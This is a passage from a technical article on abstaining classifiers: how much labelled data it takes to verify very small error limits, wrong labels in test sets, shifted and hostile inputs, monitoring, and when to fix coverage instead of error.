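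Under a raw limit, a developer who only moves the threshold on one confidence score doesn't need this correction and can place the threshold just above the most confident mistake among 2,995 cases. The true raw error then exceeds 0.1% only if the 2,995 cases include none of the most confident mistakes that make up 0.1% of all inputs, which again has a probability of 5%.

Conformal risk control limits the raw error only on average, so it can work with about a third as many cases. With n cases and no accepted errors, its condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε, so it has to reject everything when n is below 1/ε − 1. That minimum is 99 cases for a target of 1%, 999 for 0.1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. With 999 cases, though, there can be a 37% chance that the true raw error at the chosen threshold is above 0.1%.

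### What the same target costs under each limit

A rejected case can't be an accepted error, so the tester doesn't need its label. Testing a raw limit therefore takes fewer labels than testing a conditional limit with the same ε. Suppose the target is 0.1% and the system answers 20% of inputs. For the raw limit, the tester draws 2,995 inputs and labels the roughly 599 that the system answers. For the conditional limit, the tester needs 2,995 answers, which means drawing about 15,000 inputs.

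| Coverage | Raw limit: inputs | Raw limit: labels | Conditional limit: inputs | Conditional limit: labels | Highest conditional error that a clean raw test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,995 | 2,396 | 3,744 | 2,995 | 0.13% |
| 20% | 2,995 | 599 | 14,975 | 2,995 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 2,995 | 60 | 149,750 | 2,995 | 4.9% |

The raw limit needs less evidence because it guarantees less about each answer. After 599 correct answers, the tester can rule out a conditional error above 0.5%, but not one of 0.3%. An operator who wanted a conditional limit of 0.5% from the start would need nearly the same test, with 598 labelled answers.

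A limit on one class's error can require even more data when that class is rare. In the mammogram data from the first section, 864 of 114,229 scans showed cancer. To establish that the machine clears at most 1% of cancers, a tester would need 299 cancers with no misses, which would take about 39,500 scans to find. A limit of 0.1% would take nearly 400,000 scans. If the machine missed none of the 864 cancers, the lowest limit the tester could establish would be 0.35%.

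### Learning takes more data than testing

A test concerns one finished classifier, whereas a learner has to find a good one among many. Gangrade and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the largest region meeting the error limit on its training data. With high probability, the true error of the region is at most

ε + √( C × (V log n + log(C/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of training cases, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant that depends on the number of classes. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of regions is. It is the largest number of points that the family can divide into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way. The region's size falls short of the best possible by at most the same square-root term.

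When ε is tiny, that term is much larger than the target. Counting only its 1/√n part, the excess is 0.47 percentage points with the 45,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes a million cases. Counting the whole term, with V = 10 and C = 1, raises that to about 190 million. Verifying the same 0.1% takes 2,995 cases.

The formula is an upper bound for the worst case, so it doesn't show that real learners do this badly. It also doesn't account for errors being rare. Over n cases, the observed frequency of a common event fluctuates by about 1/√n, but that of an event with probability ε fluctuates by only about √(ε/n). Gangrade and colleagues aimed for a region whose error approaches the error limit as data accumulate, rather than one that meets it exactly. They cite a proof that, in certain cases, no learner of this kind can both satisfy the constraint exactly and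 approach the best possible coverage. Methods that first estimate the probability of each class can do both under an extra condition, but they are hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data.

In practice, a developer can train a classifier first and verify its error rate afterwards. The validation sets in Gangrade and colleagues' experiments held between 2,000 and 7,300 images, for error targets of 0.5% to 2%. The smallest set could not have supported a 0.1% target, because even with no errors in 2,000 cases, a developer can establish only that the error rate is at most 0.15%.

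### When the labels contain no noise

Learning takes far fewer cases when some rule in the family is always right, because the number needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Suppose the learner has a million candidate rules and picks any that fits every training case. A rule with an error above 0.1% fits all n cases with probability at most 0.999ⁿ, so the formula for several candidates applies with m = 1,000,000 and gives 16,803 cases. This is less than six times the number needed to test a single rule.

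Jiang analyzes the scoring rule described earlier, which penalizes a wrong answer K = 1/(1 − t) times as much as an abstention. For yes-or-no rules with noise-free labels and t of at least one half, the smallest shortfall a learner can guarantee is π/n, up to a constant factor, where π depends on the family of rules, K and sometimes n.

For a single cut-off on a line, π doesn't grow with the penalty. The learner can abstain between the highest example labelled "no" and the lowest labelled "yes", and answer everywhere else without error. After 1,000 examples, that gap contains about 0.2% of inputs on average.

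Now suppose the "yes" cases occupy an unknown interval. If every example so far is a "no", a short interval of "yes" cases could still lie between any two neighbouring examples. A learner that avoided any risk of error would have to abstain almost everywhere, so it does better to answer "no" and accept a small chance of being wrong. For intervals, π is about 2K once n is large. With K = 1,000, a shortfall of 10% takes on the order of 20,000 examples, compared with about ten for the single cut-off.

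In a third case, the questions concern N facts, and no fact helps to predict another. The learner should then abstain on every fact it hasn't seen. After n examples, its worst-case shortfall is the expected share of questions about unseen facts, which is on the order of N/n. With 1,000 facts, a shortfall of 1% requires roughly 100,000 examples, because the rarest facts take longest to turn up.

### How many labels it takes to choose between systems

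A developer may also need labels to choose among several systems. Kuboyama (2026) studies this problem in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* for AUGRC, which averages raw error over all coverages. The developer knows each system's predictions and confidence rankings for a fixed pool of cases, and reveals labels one at a time until the remaining labels can no longer change which system is best.

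Cases on which all candidates agree can't affect the choice if the criterion is accuracy, but they can if it is AUGRC. Suppose two systems give the same labels to two cases, but system A is more confident about case 1 and system B is more confident about case 2. If only one of the labels is wrong, the system that is less confident about that case has the better AUGRC.

Kuboyama ran 108 comparisons between small models on nine tabular datasets. On average, at least two candidates disagreed on 21% of the cases. Labeling those cases was enough to choose the best model by accuracy in all 108 comparisons, but was never enough to choose it by AUGRC. A budget of 20% of the labels was provably too small in 96 comparisons, and the developer could have worked this out before seeing any labels. Even when chosen with hindsight, the smallest set of labels that determined the winner averaged 56–57% of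 the pool.

Kuboyama also compared three confidence scores on each of ten pretrained image classifiers. Finding the score with the best AUGRC took between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score whose AUGRC was within 0.05 percentage points of the best reduced this to 50–67%.

These requirements are high partly because Kuboyama asks for certainty about the pool, whatever the unread labels are. A developer who accepts 95% confidence could estimate the difference from a random sample. Another reason is that AUGRC covers every threshold. To compare only the raw errors of two systems at fixed thresholds, the developer can skip any case that both reject or both answer with the same label, because it adds equally to both errors. If each system answers 60% of all inputs and they give the same answer on 55% of all inputs, the developer needs labels for at most 10%.

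### Wrong labels in the test set

These calculations assume the test labels are correct. If 0.1% of them are wrong, a perfect classifier that answers every case will fail the 2,995-case test 95% of the time. If 0.01% are wrong, it will still fail about a quarter of the time.

Many standard test sets have a much higher share of wrong labels than that. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets, then showed each flagged case to five workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. For two very large datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged cases.

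| Dataset | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.1% |

The average label error rate over the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

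On CIFAR-10, a classifier that gave the correct answer to all 10,000 test images would still be marked wrong on 54. A raw limit of 0.1% allows ten mistakes, so the classifier would have to abstain on at least 44 of those images to meet it. It might well be unsure about some of the 54, because the workers could not agree on a label for 32. But for 18 others, most workers agreed on a label other than the official one, and a good classifier is likely to be confident about those images.

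The more classifiers fail on an image, the more likely its label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong original labels.

A tester can learn a lot by checking every apparent mistake by hand, and at a small error target there are few to check. However, this catches a wrong label only when the classifier disagrees with it. If the label and the classifier are wrong in the same way, the case counts as correct and nobody checks it.

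This happens on a large scale in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every document and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best published model nevertheless has a reported error of only 1.2%. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels, the model must agree with wrong labels on at least 9.3% of documents. Wrong labels therefore set a minimum for the measured error only if the classifier hasn't learned to reproduce them. Larson and Leach also found that 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, which makes labels easier to memorise. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones.

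The safest remedy is to carefully relabel every accepted answer in the test, including those that match the existing label. For a raw limit of 0.1% at 20% coverage, that means about 600 cases. Estimating the share of wrong labels is much less useful. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), an audit of relabelled ImageNet data needed about 1,400 checks to estimate that share to within two percentage points, a margin twenty times the 0.1% target.

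On some tasks, careful relabelling may not be enough either. Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right. An error target of 0.1% has no clear meaning there until people agree on what counts as the right answer.

### One error in a billion

Engineers faced the limits of testing long before modern machine learning. Civil aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

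They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many classifiers resemble this case. An error target of one in a billion requires about three billion test cases without an error, which a thousand machines could process in three and a half days at a tenth of a second per case. But someone still has to determine the right answers, which at ten seconds per label would take one person about 950 years of uninterrupted work.

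An alternative is to combine several systems and let them vote. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Ruling out rare joint failures by direct testing takes as much testing as the original target did.

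Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same limit with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

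Other kinds of evidence may help close the gap, but each has limits. If a development method has succeeded on all ten earlier products, an observer with no other knowledge should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that it will fall short on the next. Small changes to a trusted design carry less risk than a new design, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Mathematical proof can rule out whole kinds of fault, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. For a cancer detector, someone would first have to define formally what cancer looks like in a scan.

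Combining such evidence with testing supports stronger claims than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that the improvement would not be dramatic. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

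In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier conclusion, with some changes. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the procedure for judging each output was correct. They recommended treating proofs as evidence that a system may have no faults, rather than evidence of a particular small failure rate. They denied having set one numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

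They also suggest setting a less strict requirement when a system first enters service and openly stating the risk this involves. Experience in use can then support stricter claims, but only up to a point. At the Moscow trial's rate of 3,800 X-rays a day, collecting enough inputs to test a raw limit of 0.01% would take eight days, while collecting enough for a limit of one in a billion would take more than 2,000 years.

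## Does a small error limit survive changed or hostile inputs?

A classifier that passes the 2,995-case test has shown a raw error below 0.1% only for inputs like those in the test. Gogulapati (2026) states in *ShiftGuard* that, for image classifiers, the calibration images and future images must be independent draws from the same population. A hospital breaks that condition when it starts using a new scanner, as does a chatbot operator who opens the service to a new country.

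### How far a change in the inputs can raise the error

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same case. Let P be the distribution of cases, meaning inputs with their true labels, on which the developer verified the limit. Let Q be the distribution in service, and let A be the event that the system answers and is wrong. Then

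raw error under Q = P(A) + (Q(A) − P(A))

≤ raw error under P + TV(P, Q)

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove the same bound for the reject rate.

Suppose a system has a raw error of exactly 0.1%, and inputs of a new kind then come to make up 1% of its traffic. The system answers all of them confidently and wrongly. Its raw error becomes

99% × 0.1% + 1% × 100% = 1.099%

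The distance between the old and new traffic is 1%, so the error on the new traffic can be at most 1.1%. In the example, one unfamiliar input in a hundred raises the error almost to that bound, which is eleven times the original limit.

The same change raises conditional error more when coverage is low, because there are fewer right answers to offset the wrong ones. Every row of the table starts from a raw error of 0.1%.

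| Coverage before | Conditional error before | Coverage after | Conditional error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.125% | 80.2% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 5% | 3.0% | 37% |

In general, conditional error can rise by at most TV(P, Q) divided by the coverage under Q. The proof uses the earlier count of 1 − e for a wrong answer, −e for a right one and 0 for a rejection, where e is now the conditional error under P. The average count is zero under P. Under Q, it equals the coverage times the rise in conditional error. Since the counts span a range of 1, the average can rise by at most TV(P, Q) from P to Q.

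A developer can allow for changed inputs by verifying a stricter limit, such as 0.05% when the target is 0.1%. That covers any change of distance up to 0.05%, but such a small change is hard to notice. If new inputs make up 0.05% of traffic, an operator must check about 6,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Tests on changed inputs

The bound describes the worst case. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, tested real classifiers, including EVA, which labels 88.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They mixed the ordinary photographs with artificially corrupted copies, photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or both. Any label given to a photograph from outside those classes counts as an error.

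The table gives the conditional error of EVA's most confident answers, averaged over coverages up to 10%.

| Confidence score | Ordinary photographs | With corrupted copies | With unknown classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two largest raw outputs | 0.16% | 0.24% | 1.04% | 0.34% |
| Distance to nearest known examples | 0.99% | 1.22% | 1.18% | 1.24% |
| Largest softmax output | 3.20% | 4.52% | 13.1% | 5.21% |
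| Energy (a smoothed largest raw output) | 8.13% | 12.8% | 27.3% | 14.1% |

Unknown classes did far more harm than corruption. The last column looks better than the fourth because unknown classes make up less than 2% of its test set, compared with about a quarter in the fourth. With the softmax score, the error rate rose again as coverage approached zero, almost to its level when the classifier answered everything. An operator who reacted to the change by raising the threshold would have increased the error rate among the remaining answers.

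The gap between the two largest raw outputs held up best, probably because an input from an unknown class often produces no output that is clearly the largest. Its error still rose more than sixfold. Its advantage over softmax also disappeared on two more natural changes, wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and product reviews by new users. Softmax error among the most confident answers rose from 1.14% to 1.88% on the reviews and hardly changed on the photographs.

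Liang and colleagues compared scores while varying coverage. They did not set a threshold on ordinary inputs and then apply it to changed ones, so their results don't show whether a verified limit would have failed or how coverage would have changed. Rabanser and Papernot also varied coverage when they tested a classifier on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The classifier fell further short of perfect ranking on these images, and they recommend pairing abstention with a way to detect changed inputs.

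*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a promise made in advance. The calibration questions came from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia, and the new questions came from NewsQA, which is based on news articles. The system had to answer at least 60% of the new questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. With Llama-3-8B, a simple method without a guarantee reported that both conditions were met in 99.9% of resamples of the data. These reports were all wrong, and 27.8% of the answers were errors. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method reported success in only one resample, again wrongly, since 21.9% of the answers were errors, with 61.4% of the questions answered.

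Liu and colleagues point out that an operator can estimate coverage on the new inputs without labels, by counting how many pass the threshold. The error rate, however, depends on the right answers, which unlabelled inputs don't include.

One way around this is to reweight the old labelled cases. If Q gives an input w(x) times the probability that P does, and the right answers haven't changed, then

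raw error under Q = average over P of w(X) × (1 if answered and wrong, otherwise 0)

Weighting works only for inputs that also occur under P. The new 1% in the worked example does not occur under P, so no weight can represent it. Estimating the weights also requires many cases. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, a method given the weights always certified both conditions with 16,384 cases. Their practical method, which estimates the weights, needed 1,048,576, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

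On the news questions, the practical method certified nothing in any of the 2,000 runs. Judging by the labels afterward, this was probably correct, since at 10% error Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Total variation distance offers no protection against an attacker. Someone who finds a single confident mistake can send that input repeatedly, with tiny variations, until it makes up nearly all the traffic. The distance and the raw error are then both close to 1. A threshold fixed in advance can prevent this only if the system never accepts a mistake.

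Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the system inspect a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to answer. They assume two classes and a fixed, noise-free rule that determines every label, including those of hostile inputs. The rule belongs to a known family with VC dimension d, and the learner has n labelled examples from an ordinary distribution P. The test inputs can come from any distribution Q. The definitions then use a different distribution for each quantity:

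- Error is the probability that an input from Q gets a wrong answer. This is raw error on whatever arrives.
- The reject rate is the probability that an input from P gets no answer.

Rejections are counted on P because no method can guarantee answers to many inputs from Q. If Q looks nothing like the training data, rejecting every input from Q may be the only safe choice.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

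1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival rule in the family that also fits them all, but disagrees with h on accepted inputs amounting to more than a share ε of the batch.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again. Stop when there is no such rival left.

The true rule fits all the labelled examples. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would be a rival and the search would continue. So when the search stops, the raw error on the batch is at most ε. Every round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, which keeps rejections low on new inputs from P.

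The guarantee holds even when the attacker knows h and rewrites as much of an ordinary batch as they like. For a batch of n inputs, the error is at most ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ the share of the original inputs that the system would reject is at most

(1/n) × [ (2d/ε) × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ]

With d = 10, δ = 5% and an error target of 0.1%, keeping rejections to 10% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and a batch of the same size. Lowering the rejection limit to 0.1% raises both numbers to about 600 million. Part of this data requirement is unavoidable, because for some families of rules the number of examples needed to bring errors plus rejections down to ε grows like d/ε², compared with roughly d/ε when the inputs do not change.

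Label noise is a more serious obstacle for very small targets. Suppose the best rule in the family is wrong on up to a fraction η of cases under both distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee both an error and a reject rate below √(η/8). If η is 0.1%, that bound is 1.1%, so a learner that guarantees a raw error of at most 0.1% on hostile inputs cannot also guarantee that it will reject less than 1.1% of ordinary ones.

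Like any raw limit, this one gives little assurance about individual answers when the system declines most of the batch.

### Forcing the system to decline

An attacker who can't cause wrong answers may still be able to cause rejections. Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, answers 80% of them and sends the other 2,000 to human reviewers. An attacker adds 10,000 inputs a day that are strange enough for the system to decline. The reviewers now receive 12,000 cases, and genuine cases wait longer. Raw error halves, as in the earlier example of padding, and coverage drops to 40%. An operator who lowers the threshold to restore coverage will let through more mistakes.

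Attackers can also make a learning system abstain on genuine inputs. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) study a stream into which an attacker can insert any number of inputs. The system answers or abstains on each one, then sees the right label. Every mistake counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was genuine. They show that, over T inputs and for any α between 0 and 1, some attack on a very simple family of rules forces either at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected abstentions on genuine inputs. For a million inputs, this gives the following trade-off.

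| To expect fewer mistakes than | The system must expect at least this many abstentions on genuine inputs |
|---|---|
| 31 | 500 |
| 1 | 15,800 |
| 0.03 | 500,000 |

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that a system can match this trade-off, up to constant factors, when the attacker must choose the inserted inputs in advance. For a family with VC dimension d, the system makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d × T^(1−α) abstentions on genuine inputs. Cutting mistakes tenfold therefore means about ten times as many abstentions.

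The trade-off nearly disappears if the system has access to the exact distribution of genuine inputs. Over a million inputs, such a system makes at most about 48d mistakes and abstains on average on no more than two genuine inputs, even when the attacker adapts to its behaviour. A large record of genuine inputs from before an attack should help for the same reason, although the theorem assumes the distribution is known exactly.

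### What monitoring can miss

The reject rate is the easiest thing to monitor, because it needs no labels. It rises quickly when many strange inputs arrive, but inputs that the system accepts with confidence don't raise it. In the worked example with 80% coverage, the raw error rises elevenfold while the reject rate falls from 20% to 19.8%. With 10,000 inputs a day, the reject rate ordinarily varies by about 0.4 percentage points, which would hide that drop.

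Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet only on lower-case handwritten letters, then tested it on two changed test sets. One added capitals, and the other added many near-copies of letters that a classifier had misread.

| Test inputs | Reject rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21% | 0.02% |
| With capitals | 46% | 0.8% |
| With repeated mistakes | 24% | 77% |

An alarm on the reject rate would have sounded for the capitals, which SelectiveNet handled fairly well, and might have stayed silent during the attack. (The 77% is higher than a test set that is half ordinary letters could produce, so it probably describes the altered letters alone.)

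An operator can also compare incoming inputs with the calibration inputs, for example by training a second classifier to tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues used a simple version of this to reject suspicious handwritten letters, with low error and few rejections of ordinary ones. The comparison can catch unusual inputs even when the original classifier is confident about them, but it can't detect that the right answer for a familiar input has changed, for example when a new law changes which images are illegal.

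Labelling a random sample of recent answers measures the error directly. In the example with 80% coverage, an operator could label 300 answers and raise an alarm if three or more are wrong. The alarm would sound for 78% of samples after the change and fewer than 1% before it. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise in errors from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers, with similar reliability takes about 10,000 labels. Labels can also arrive late, as in the mammogram data, where confirming a cancer could take up to a year.

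A sample of answers also contains no rejected inputs, so the operator has to sample those separately to find out whether the system is turning away ordinary users. Labeling a rejected input gives its true class, but not whether it came from an ordinary user or an attacker.

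## When is it better to fix coverage and minimise error?

An error limit doesn't restrict how many cases the system declines, and people usually have to handle those cases. The coverage-constrained form limits that workload by setting a minimum coverage, c₀, and minimising errors subject to that minimum.

### The same frontier from the other side

When the designer knows the local error r(x), the solution is again to accept the safest inputs first. The earlier proof compared a threshold rule a* with a rival rule a and gave

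t × (coverage of a* − coverage of a) ≥ raw error of a* − raw error of a

If the threshold t gives a* a coverage of exactly c₀, any rival that meets the floor covers at least as much. The left-hand side is then zero or negative, so the rival's raw error can't be lower than that of a*.

In the four-group stream from earlier, a raw error limit of 1% gave 83.2% coverage. Setting a coverage floor of 83.2% and minimising error gives the same system, with the same 1% raw error. If the floor falls inside a group of tied inputs, the system again chooses among them at random.

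At a fixed coverage, the choice between raw and conditional error makes no difference. Answering more inputs than the coverage floor requires wouldn't help, because the extra inputs are at least as risky as those already accepted.

Fixing coverage and minimising error goes back to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, Pietraszek (2005) called a two-class version the bounded-abstention model and minimised the cost of mistakes per answered case. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* returned to raw error in 2019. Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet, published the same year, also fixes coverage. According to Pugnana and colleagues, most methods now do so.

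### What gives way when inputs get harder

The two forms agree only while the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose that on a bad day, group A (the safest) shrinks from 40% to 20% of the four-group stream, while C grows from 20% to 30% and D (the riskiest) from 10% to 20%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 inputs if the operator still knows every local error.

| Day and rule | Coverage | Cases for reviewers | Wrong answers | Conditional error |
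|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, any of the rules below | 83.2% | 1,680 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Bad day, raw limit of 1% | 63.6% | 3,640 | 100 | 1.6% |
| Bad day, coverage floor of 83.2% | 83.2% | 1,680 | 278 | 3.3% |
| Bad day, threshold left unchanged | 69.8% | 3,020 | 131 | 1.9% |

Under the error limit, coverage falls and the reviewers' workload more than doubles. Under the coverage floor, the workload stays the same but the number of wrong answers nearly triples. If an operator sets a threshold once and never adjusts it, the workload and the number of wrong answers both rise (last row), whichever limit the operator meant to enforce.

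Coverage can change greatly when the inputs change, even if the threshold stays the same. Pugnana and colleagues set thresholds for coverages between 70% and 99% on ordinary images, then gave the classifiers images made of random pixels. For classifiers of house numbers, most methods declined nearly all of the random images when the target coverage was 90% or lower. But most methods answered nearly all of the random images when the classifiers were built for one set of tissue images.

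### When reviewers' time is the limit

Reviewer capacity is the clearest reason to fix coverage. Pietraszek considers a steady flow of cases and a person who can process only some of them. The largest share the classifier may decline is then

reviews per day / cases per day

If a classifier receives 10,000 cases a day and people can review only 800 of them, it can abstain on at most 8%, so its coverage must be at least 92%. *Classification of intrusion detection alerts using abstaining classifiers* describes a setting like this, where security analysts review alerts from software that raises many false alarms.

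In the four-group stream, a raw limit of 1% would send these reviewers 1,680 cases a day, 880 more than they can review. After five days they would be 4,400 cases behind, and a real attack could sit unread in the queue even though the classifier met its limit. A coverage floor of 92% leads to 194 wrong answers a day instead of 100, but the reviewers can keep up with the cases on which the classifier abstains.

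Even 92% coverage is slightly too low if the system applies a threshold to each case as it arrives. If it declines 8% of cases on average, the daily number varies around 800 with a standard deviation of 27. Reviewers can't use spare time on a quiet day to clear cases that haven't arrived yet, so a backlog builds up, averaging about 200 cases after 100 days. The operator can avoid this by aiming for slightly higher coverage. If decisions can wait until the end of the day, the system can instead rank all 10,000 cases and send reviewers exactly the 800 it is least confident about.

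Some organisations have several reviewers with different amounts of time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each person or model its own long-run capacity limit, to reflect availability, workload and staffing.

Overloaded reviewers may also make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical workload is 50. The paper's system sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases a person receives, and accounts for how many that person has already handled. In one of the paper's fatigue curves, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, soon peaks at 100%, and falls to 85% by the time the expert has handled a number of cases equal to 37.5% of the session's length.

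At equal coverage, the system was more accurate than earlier deferral methods that assume constant human performance. The experts were simulated, so the size of the gain depends on the assumed fatigue curves. But if real reviewers tire in a similar way, an error limit that sends them twice as many cases could increase total mistakes.

### Setting coverage without labels

An operator can measure coverage by counting how many inputs pass the threshold, without knowing the correct answers. To reach 92% coverage, the operator collects recent unlabelled inputs, ranks them by confidence and sets the threshold so that 92% pass.

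With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the coverage is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000) ≈ 0.27 percentage points

The true coverage will therefore usually be within about half a point of 92%, or about 50 reviews a day. Geifman and El-Yaniv use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a more cautious margin:

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For n = 10,000 and a failure probability δ of 5%, the margin is 1.4 points. This calculation assumes the threshold is fixed in advance, but a related result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives the same margin for all thresholds at once. The theoretical allowance in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* is much larger, at 28 points for 10,000 inputs. It would rule out any abstention under an 8% limit, so it is of little practical use at this scale.

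An error rate is harder to measure than coverage. With 10,000 labelled inputs and a true raw error of 0.1%, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points, about a third of the error rate. The operator would also need new labels whenever the inputs changed, whereas resetting a coverage threshold requires only a new count.

Coverage must be measured on inputs that the network has not trained on. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax threshold to accept 75% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it accepted only 64% of the test images. A SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage, with its built-in cut-off, accepted 80%. Over six coverage targets, softmax missed the target by an average of 12.0 percentage points and SelectiveNet by 3.6. Resetting the threshold on separate unlabelled images largely removes this gap.

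Pugnana and colleagues tested this kind of calibration across their 44 datasets. The methods reached at least their target coverage in 40–57% of two-class tests. That is about what chance would produce, since a threshold aimed exactly at the target should fall short about half the time. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the best method passed about 98% of two-class tests, and four methods passed every test with more classes. Most misses were small, but a few were larger than ten points.

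They then gave 16 of the methods a conditional error limit instead. The strictest limit was a tenth of the error from always guessing the most common class. At that limit, average coverage ranged from about 16% for the worst method to 56% for the best. The worst method's measured error was about three times the limit, although the calibration procedure was meant to keep it within the limit with 99.9% probability. A bank that had to plan its staffing would find the coverage targets much easier to work with.

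A classifier can meet its overall coverage target and still answer few cases from a rare class. On seven datasets where the smaller class made up at most a quarter of the cases, 11 of the 18 methods more than halved that class's share of the answers at 70% coverage, so they answered fewer than about 35% of the rare cases. *MOBA* (Guan, 2019) sets a separate limit on abstentions for each true class and minimises the error on both classes. However, the operator then needs labels to know which class a declined case belongs to, which removes the main practical advantage of fixing coverage.

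### When there is no usable error target

Sometimes a team can't reach its error target, as with the language model that couldn't meet a conditional limit of even 5%. It may also have too few labelled cases to check whether it has met the target.

A team can always meet a coverage floor and then report the error it measured, with its uncertainty. But fixing coverage doesn't make that error acceptable. If the lowest achievable error is 8% and the task requires 1% or less, the team shouldn't use the system.

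In other cases, the goal is a good ranking rather than a low error rate. A lender, for example, may want a model that ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this as the probability that a random borrower who defaults gets a higher risk score than a random one who repays. Each mistake involves a pair of borrowers, so the AUC doesn't translate directly into a number of wrong answers. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, therefore fix the coverage and maximise the AUC among the accepted cases, abstaining on a middle band of scores.

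### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Researchers also fix coverage to compare methods, because when every method answers the same number of cases, they only have to count mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues designed one-sided prediction for small error targets, but they also tested it at fixed coverage. The table gives raw errors at about 90% coverage.

| Dataset | One-sided prediction | Softmax thresholding | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
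|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.67% | 6.52% | 6.45% | 6.14% |
| SVHN | 1.01% | 1.04% | 1.31% | 1.06% |
| Cats & Dogs | 1.74% | 2.28% | 3.3% | 2.50% |

One-sided prediction did best on all three datasets, though on SVHN it made only about eight fewer mistakes than softmax in 26,000 images. The authors were surprised that a method built for small error targets also worked well at high coverage.

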